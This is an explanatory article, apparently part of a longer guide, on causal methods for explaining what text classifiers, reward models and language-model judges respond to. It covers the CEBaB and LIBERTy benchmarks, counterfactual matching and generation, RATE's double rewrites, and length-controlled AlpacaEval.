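| LSTM | 0.89 / 1.00 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.50 |

The S-learner beat the conditional difference in all 12 comparisons and had the lowest L2 distance for every model here. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that Approx, which matches reviews on their concept labels, did best overall. Its clearest advantage was in the norm difference.

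That advantage may come partly from the size of the estimates. An Approx estimate is the difference between two real outputs, so it tends to be about as large as an actual change. The other two methods use averages, which are smaller when individual changes point in different directions. The norm difference therefore favours Approx even when its estimates are no closer to the actual changes.

Abraham and colleagues also trained versions of the models with three classes and with two. Averaging the published errors over the four models and three distances gives:

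| Number of classes | Random guess | Conditional difference | S-learner | Approx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Approx has a clear lead only with two classes. Still, both leading methods use only observed data, and methods with access to the model's internals did no better overall. For BERT with five classes, iterative nullspace projection had a cosine distance of 0.59, slightly lower than Approx's, but its norm difference of 0.73 was much higher. TCAV's cosine distance was 1.00, the same as a random guess.

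### Is the test fair to the conditional difference?

The conditional difference predicts the same effect of a concept change for every review, but the ICaCE error is measured on individual reviews. A correct estimate of the average effect can therefore score worse than a prediction of no effect. Suppose that improving the service raises a model's output from 0 to 1 for 20 reviews in every 100 and leaves it unchanged for the other 80. The causal concept effect is 0.2. Predicting 0.2 for every review is off by 0.8 for the 20 reviews and by 0.2 for the other 80, which gives an average error of 0.32. Predicting no effect gives an average error of 0.2.

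Something similar probably happened in CEBaB. If a method always predicts no change, its L2 distance and norm difference are equal, because both are the length of the actual change. TCAV's scores on these two measures for the two-class BERT were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, and its cosine distance was 1.00, which suggests that it predicted almost no change. Always predicting no change would then give an L2 distance of about 0.3, compared with 0.51 for the conditional difference.

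Abraham and colleagues chose individual effects because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input. Their appendix also defines an error for average effects, but they did not score the methods on it. The results therefore show that the conditional difference estimates effects on single reviews poorly, but not how well it estimates average effects.

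This objection doesn't remove the problem of confounding. The S-learner adjusts for the other concepts and its estimates can vary from review to review, so either property could explain its lead over the conditional difference. CEBaB is probably a mild test of confounding, because about 85% of its texts are edits, and changing one concept on its own weakens the correlations in diners' own reviews. The conditional difference could do worse on unedited reviews.

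### Training a second model to predict the change

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second model, the proxy, to predict what f would return for a counterfactual text. The proxy learns to copy f's outputs on ordinary texts. It also learns from pairs of original and counterfactual texts. It receives the original and a marker for the desired change, such as "service becomes good", and has to predict f's output on the counterfactual.

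Another version of the proxy stores each concept in a chosen part of its internal representation. To predict the effect of good service on a review, the analyst replaces the service part of that review's representation with the same part from any review with good service, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tried two sources of training pairs. The first, the human edits in CEBaB's training set, gave 19,684 pairs. The second gave 74,574 by pairing reviews with the same rule as Approx, so it needs only labelled texts and the outputs of f. They report that both sources led to better results on CEBaB than earlier methods.

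The proxy predicted ratings about as well as the original model, so its developers suggest it could even replace that model. But Gat and colleagues point out that analysts have to train a new proxy for each model they want to explain.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Gat and colleagues then tested whether a language model could write the counterfactuals. They explained DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2, again using the human-written edits in CEBaB as the reference. They averaged the errors over 24 concept changes, and the table below also averages over the five models and the three distances.

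They also proposed a new matching method. It trains a text encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that a review's nearest neighbours are suitable substitutes for its counterfactual. The encoder learns to place each review close to versions that ChatGPT wrote with the right concept changed and to real reviews with the right labels, and far from texts where the wrong concept changed. After training, the method needs no more text from ChatGPT.

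| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
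| Random match with the desired concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching on propensity scores | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generated texts had about half the error of matches. A generated text keeps most of the original review, while a match is a different diner's review of a different meal. The matching methods also had few reviews to choose from, because Gat and colleagues set aside only half of the exclusive training set as candidates. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error of the learned matching fell to 0.09. Learned matching can find a good counterfactual if the candidates include one, but a real log rarely contains one.

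Using ten texts instead of one reduced the error of every method. Ten random matches had a lower error (0.54) than a single match from Approx (0.58), although random matching ignores the confounders. A low error on this test can therefore come from averaging away noise as well as from removing bias. For the learned matching, the error was lowest with about 20 matches and rose beyond that, as the extra matches became less similar.

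Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. The concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote many of the tweets and all the reference counterfactuals. The matching methods could use only tweets about other subjects. Averaged over the results for one and ten texts, the error was 0.39 for ChatGPT's counterfactuals, 0.59 for the learned matching and 0.66 for random matching. The references may have given generation an advantage, because one language model was predicting the edits of another.

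### Counterfactuals from a known process

LIBERTy, a benchmark by Toker and colleagues, creates counterfactuals by rerunning a fully specified process with one concept changed. They designed it this way to avoid relying on anyone's judgment of what makes a good edit. They released it in January 2026 and published it in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July.

LIBERTy has three datasets:

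- In interviews with nurses, the model predicts whether a nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work.
- In patients' descriptions of their symptoms, it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- In job applicants' personal statements, it rates the applicant on a three-point scale.

Each dataset has a causal graph and, for every concept, an equation that includes random noise. The background circumstances are the noise values, a made-up persona and a template for the text's structure. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, with its settings fixed so that it doesn't choose words at random.

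Constructing a counterfactual means keeping the background circumstances the same, setting one concept to a new value, and recalculating everything that depends on that concept. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated values.

In the interviews, for example, the equation for a nurse's department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise),

with the result limited to between 0 and 3. Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, race is 0 for a Black nurse, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. Toker and colleagues invented the equation, so it isn't evidence about real nurses. If the noise is 0.8, a Black male nurse gets 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. Changing his gender gives 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. The counterfactual interview therefore changes both the nurse's gender and the department, as it does in an example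 that Toker and colleagues print.

#### Scoring the order

Besides the average of the three distances, LIBERTy has a score based on order-faithfulness, which checks whether the method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes to the same text for each output class.

Suppose the actual effects of two changes are (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1). A method predicts effects of (−0.2, 0, +0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3), whose difference is (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1). The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. The final score is the average over texts and pairs of changes, and a perfect score is 1.

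#### The results

Toker and colleagues explained the outputs of three models they had trained on the datasets (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and two they had not (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). The matching methods averaged three matches. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals, with instructions about which concepts to keep fixed.

| Method | Average error | Order score | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
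|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching with an encoder that had no extra training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

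The best method used a DeBERTa encoder that Toker and colleagues had trained on the same task as the explained models. They suggest that this training helps the encoder find texts that are similar in ways that matter for the task. The method did especially well when the explained model was also DeBERTa, probably because the two had learned to respond to similar features. Its lead was much smaller for GPT-4o. Training such an encoder requires the correct answers for the task.

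This result conflicts with the one on CEBaB, where an encoder trained to predict ratings did no better than random matching when each method used one match, possibly because such an encoder matches reviews with similar ratings. If the food becomes terrible, the counterfactual review should have a much lower rating, but the match may be a review with terrible food and the same rating as before, which would make the estimated effect too small. The same problem could arise in LIBERTy, however, so this doesn't explain why the method did so well there.

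The order score of 0.49 for generated counterfactuals is about what guessing the signs at random would give. Some individual scores were much lower, such as 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the symptom descriptions. Ties are a likely cause. If two rewrites both leave the model's output unchanged, the predicted difference is zero, so it can't match the sign of a real difference.

Toker and colleagues also ranked concepts by the average size of their effects. The fine-tuned encoder ordered 78% to 88% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 69% to 84% for Approx and 48% to 77% for generated counterfactuals. This test would suit the conditional difference better than CEBaB did, but Toker and colleagues did not include that method, the S-learner, the learned matching from Gat and colleagues, or the weighting and doubly robust estimators. LIBERTy therefore supports matching but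 provides no evidence about the simplest methods based on observed data.

### Why the ranking reversed

Generated counterfactuals gave better estimates than matching on CEBaB but worse ones on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how each benchmark gets its reference counterfactuals. CEBaB's workers edited a text to change one concept, and a language model does much the same when asked for a counterfactual. A good score on CEBaB may therefore show only that the language model edits text the way people do.

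In LIBERTy, the reference depends on the equations, which Gemini can't access. Gemini may have learned that gender can affect which department a nurse works in, but that isn't enough to determine whether this particular nurse would move from psychiatry to intensive care. Matches come from the same process as the references, so they reflect how the concepts vary together.

This explanation is plausible, but other differences may contribute. GPT-4o wrote both the matches and the references, so they may share features that Gemini's edits lack. GPT-4o also writes each counterfactual from scratch, which can alter details unrelated to the concept. In the printed example, the interviewer calls the original nurse "James" but greets the counterfactual nurse without using a name. LIBERTy counts any resulting change in the output as part of the effect of gender, although an analyst might regard it as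 noise.

The choice of prompt seems less important. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts on the applicants' statements and describe the one they used as the best. Another prompt had a lower error in their results, 0.54 instead of 0.57, but a difference of 0.03 would not change the overall ranking.

The reversal also had an exception. When GPT-4o rated the applicants, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder.

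All the texts in LIBERTy are synthetic, and people might express the same concepts differently. Toker and colleagues asked 13 annotators to check a sample. The annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the applicants' statements. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 on average for how plausibly the same person could have written both versions. Toker and colleagues argue that synthetic text is enough for comparing explanation methods, because each method has to describe the model's behaviour wherever the model's inputs come from. That is reasonable, but the best method for these texts may not be the best for a company's own log.

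### Running a small test

An analyst can check an estimate on their own data with far fewer pairs than these benchmarks use. Suppose the model for the 1,000 restaurant reviews is now a black box, the conditional difference for service is 0.4, and the S-learner's estimate is 0.1. The analyst wants to know which is closer to the true effect.

1. Decide what should change along with the concept. If the S-learner adjusts for food, its estimate leaves the food alone, and so should the edits.
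2. Draw 50 reviews at random from the log, leaving out any that helped to fit the estimator.
3. Have someone who can't see the model's outputs rewrite the service in each review, from bad to good or from good to bad. Editing only the bad reviews might not give the overall average.
4. Mix the originals and rewrites together and have other people label them. Fix or discard any pair in which another concept changed.
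5. Run the model on both versions, and subtract the output for bad service from the output for good service.

Suppose the average change is 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2 ÷ √50 = 0.028, so the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.19. This rules out 0.4 and is consistent with 0.1.

Ranking two concepts with similar effects takes more pairs. If the effects are 0.30 and 0.25, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reviews, the analyst needs about 125 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Editing each review once for each concept makes the comparison more precise than using separate reviews for the two concepts.

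Editing reviews need not be expensive. Abraham and colleagues paid $0.25 for each edit, so editing 125 reviews for two concepts would cost about $63, plus the cost of checking. A language model can write the first drafts of the edits, as long as people check them for unintended changes, such as a more cheerful tone.

It also helps to have a second person rewrite about 20 of the same reviews. If the model's outputs on the two versions often differ by 0.1, a method that misses the actual change by 0.1 on a single review may be as accurate as the test can measure. A difference in the average matters more. If one person's edits raise the output by 0.05 more on average than the other's, the confidence interval does not include that uncertainty, and more edits from the same person will not remove it.

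The test is much less reliable for total effects, because the editor has to guess how much an improvement in service would also raise diners' opinion of the food. To avoid guessing, the analyst could randomise the service in a real restaurant and collect new reviews, or limit the test to the direct effect.

When the estimate and the test disagree, the analyst should first read the pairs with the largest errors. If the rewrites also made the food sound better, the edits need correcting. If they changed only the description of the service, the analyst should look for something else in the log that tends to accompany good service and raises the output.

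## A worked application: what reward models and language-model judges respond to

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. A language-model judge is a general language model instructed to choose the better of two responses. Developers use both to train and rank chatbots, so if length, flattery or bullet points raise the scores, chatbots can become wordier or more flattering without becoming more useful.

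Instructions alone may not prevent this. An early judge prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", but only a measurement can show whether the judge complies. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), reward models that return a single score are still the default, but DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use language models that grade responses against written criteria. All of these systems can produce a log of responses and verdicts.

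### From a log of scores to an estimate for length

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers on file with their scores from a reward model. A script counts the words and labels the longer half "long". Longer answers may also be more complete, so people label whether each one covers the whole question. The numbers are made up:

| Length | Covers the whole question | Number of answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
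| Long | Yes | 350 | 3.3 |
| Long | No | 150 | 1.3 |
| Short | Yes | 150 | 3.0 |
| Short | No | 350 | 1.0 |

The mean score is 2.7 for long answers and 1.6 for short ones, so the raw difference is 1.1. Among equally complete answers, the difference is only 0.3.

Completeness could be a confounder, because a careful writer may produce answers that are both long and complete, or a mediator, because someone who sets out to write more may also cover more of the question. Adjusting for completeness is right in either case, because the developer wants to know whether padding raises the score, which is a direct effect of length.

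A script can count words exactly, but completeness is a matter of judgement. If 10% of the completeness labels were wrong at random, the adjusted estimate would be about 0.6 instead of 0.3.

The labels may also omit a feature that affects the score, such as typos. Suppose typos lower the average score by 0.3 for short answers and by 0.1 for long ones. Typos then account for 0.2 of the adjusted difference, and length itself for only 0.1. An editor who changed the length of some answers but left the typos in place would find an effect of 0.1.

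The raw difference could lead to a bad decision. If the developer subtracted 1.1 from the score of every long answer to remove the "length bias", complete long answers would fall to 2.2, well below the 3.0 for complete short ones. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to be brief even when a question needs a long answer.

Flattery and formatting have other likely confounders. An answer that agrees with the user may score well because the user is right. Bullet points are common in answers to how-to questions, which may be easier to answer well. Comparing several answers to the same prompt removes differences between questions, but not differences in quality between the answers.

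### Why RATE rewrites each answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) used a language model as the editor. They compare the conditional difference, which they call the naive method, with an estimate of the average effect of changing one attribute while the rest of the response stays the same.

Having a language model rewrite each answer once and comparing the rewrite with the original can give the wrong estimate, because GPT-4o, the model used for the rewrites, also corrects typos unasked. In the made-up log, lengthening a short answer would raise its score by 0.1 for length and 0.3 for the corrected typos, a total of 0.4. Shortening a long answer would lower its score by 0.1 for length and raise it by 0.1 for the typos, so the score would not change. The average of 0.4 and 0 is 0.2, twice the true effect of length.

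RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite to restore the original value of the attribute, and compares the two rewrites. Let R be the reward and Re(y, w) a rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w. The estimated effect is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for an answer that has the attribute,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an answer that doesn't.

Both versions now have their typos corrected, so the difference in the made-up log is 0.1 in either direction.

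One test measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate, RATE, stayed close to zero.

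A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and gradually changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. Length should have little effect on such a classifier. The naive estimate of length's effect changed a lot with the mix, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

#### The assumptions behind the second rewrite

The proof that RATE is correct on average needs two assumptions:

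- The unintended changes follow the same pattern whichever way the attribute changes. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
- The unintended changes add to the reward separately from everything else, so a typo costs as much in a long answer as in a short one.

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a longer answer has to contain something more. If lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them, RATE's estimate of the effect of length will include the value of those facts. Shortening can also leave the added facts in place. In one example, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives mentions "smaller form factors". After GPT-4o has lengthened and then shortened the list, that entry still explains that the drives are smaller than hard disks. The two rewrites may then differ less in length than the long and short answers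 in the log do, which alone would make RATE's estimate smaller.

Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly sampled answers to everyday questions, along with their rewrites for length. The averages are:

| Original answers | Original score | After first rewrite | After second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer again) |

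The raw difference between the long and short originals is 0.014. The average effect is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few for an estimate, but the first row shows why the second rewrite matters. The short answers gained 0.029 when GPT-4o lengthened them and kept 0.025 of that after it shortened them again, so most of the gain did not depend on the extra length.

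#### What changed for real reward models

Across several leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effect estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

This could change which reward model a developer chooses. The company NCSOFT built a model to correct several biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that the new model reduced the length bias less than the naive figures implied, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on the naive figures would expect too much from switching.

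Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so RATE is affordable. Toker and colleagues found that generated counterfactuals did badly on LIBERTy, but this is only a partial objection to RATE. Its rewrites are meant to hold everything else fixed, so it estimates a direct effect and doesn't require predicting which other concepts would change.

### Comparing chatbots at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots with a language-model judge. In 2024, the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It compared each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. A chatbot's win rate was the judge's probability of preferring its answer, averaged over the instructions.

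Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change a model's win rate. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction),

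where d is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The first term measures how good the chatbot is relative to the baseline, and the last accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds less and less. Setting d to zero removes the length term and gives the predicted win rate at equal length.

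Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted win rate is logistic(0.21) = 55%. At equal length, it would be logistic(−0.4) = 40%.

The corrected win rate measures the direct effect of the chatbot on the judge's preference, with length held equal. The treatment is which chatbot wrote the answer, and length is a mediator, so the corrected rate does not measure the effect of length on the judge. The correction uses the regression adjustment described earlier.

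#### How the rankings changed

The correction reduced the baseline's range under the two prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed which chatbot looked better:

| Chatbot | Raw win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% |

Of the first two, Snorkel's model had the higher raw win rate, and its answers were nearly twice as long as the other's. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places.

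Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers without knowing which chatbots wrote them. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation across 38 chatbots from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The higher correlation suggests that the original judge gave length more weight than people do. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the voters may also like long answers.

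#### What the regression leaves out

The correction assumes that nothing missing from the regression affects both an answer's length and the judge's verdict, but completeness probably does. If a chatbot's longest answers are also its most complete, the length term will include some of the value of their content, and setting the term to zero will also remove credit for that content.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this problem. They cut almost all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The bad answers were now all short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. It predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the prediction to 12.2%.

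They also compared the regression with two other corrections:

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when asked to be brief or wordy | Percentage points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Stratification | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Stratification calculated one win rate for answers longer than the baseline's and another for shorter answers, then averaged the two. It probably performed so badly in the last column because the few good answers that hadn't been cut short made up most of the "longer" group, which counted for half of the result.

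The same regression can include other features, such as whether an answer contains a list. The chatbots in these tests are from early 2024 or before, so the numbers provide little evidence about current judges.

### Explaining verdicts with many concepts

Later work labels many concepts at once instead of testing one suspected bias. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) explained the preferences of humans, two reward models and nine language-model judge setups in eight domains, including travel, food, law and software. Each domain had 800 pairs of answers, half for finding concepts and half for fitting and testing the explanation.

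Their method has four steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads batches of pairs and proposes concepts that might explain why one answer won, such as clarity or expertise.
2. It labels each pair 1 if the first answer fits a concept better, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal. In another version, it scores each answer from 1 to 7 and subtracts.
3. A logistic regression predicts the verdict from the labels. Each concept's weight has a part shared by all domains and a part specific to one, and a penalty pushes small weights to zero.
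4. The weights become the explanation. A weight β corresponds to a rise of about 50β% in the probability of winning, so a weight of 0.1 raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%.

This is an S-learner applied to pairs. If its assumptions held, each weight would measure the direct effect of a concept with the other labelled concepts held fixed. Calderon and colleagues say that the method is not causal, but that regression can give a useful approximation when the relevant confounders are included.

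The regression correctly predicted about 78% to 85% of the judges' verdicts, but only 70% of the reward models' and 66% of people's. Guessing would get 50%. Much of what determines a reward model's choice is therefore either missing from the labels or combines in ways that a linear formula can't represent, so the estimated effects may be confounded.

The labels are another possible source of error. In a check with six human annotators, in 85% of cases Gemini's labels were at least as close to the majority view as an individual annotator's. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the judges, and the regression predicted its verdicts best. If it made the same mistakes when labelling and judging, that could partly explain the result.

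The results cannot show much about length because, in six of the eight domains, Calderon and colleagues used only pairs of similar length from Reddit and Stack Overflow. This form of matching keeps length from confounding the other concepts.

#### Reading the weights

People's votes favoured clarity, authority and confidence. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight in people's votes. Calderon and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers are less able to check the facts and like answers that sound expert.

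The regression's penalty may also explain the zero for accuracy, because it can drop one of two correlated concepts, as the lasso did with the leukaemia genes. People gave high weight to expertise and depth of knowledge, which are probably correlated with accuracy. Accuracy could therefore influence their votes even though its estimated weight is zero.

Raw differences would probably make nearly all of these concepts look important, since good answers tend to be clear, accurate and relevant at once. A developer deciding what to fix in a judge would then have a long list and little reason to start with any one item.

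#### Testing the weights by changing the answers

To test the explanations, Calderon and colleagues asked a language model to write answers that followed a judge's four highest-weighted concepts. The judge then compared these with answers written without such guidance. As a control, they repeated the test with four concepts chosen at random. The table gives the win rates, with ties counting as half:

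| Judge or reward model | Writer | Top four concepts | Four random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM (reward model) | GPT-4o mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM (reward model) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The top concepts beat the random ones every time. This is evidence from an intervention, because the writer changed the answers. But the writer changed four concepts together and could have changed others too, including length, so the test supports each set of concepts more than any single weight. The test also doesn't show that choosing concepts by regression works better than choosing them by raw difference, because the control used random concepts instead of the four with the largest raw differences.

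### Work from 2026

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also looks for concepts automatically, concentrating on cases where language-model judges and people disagree. It found that sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into many separate features, gave far more interpretable concepts than an older statistical method and predicted verdicts about as well. But predicting verdicts well doesn't show that changing a concept would change the verdict.

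*RewardExplainer* (2026) reduced the preferences of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to 15 general patterns. Some concern the substance of an answer, such as explaining a choice by comparing it with the alternatives. Others concern surface presentation, so preferences for presentation are still among the things to test.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that regressions like the one by Calderon and colleagues can't capture how a judge trades one attribute off against another, because they use a single set of weights per judge. For example, a judge might reward extra length only when the answer is correct, which a regression without an interaction term would miss.
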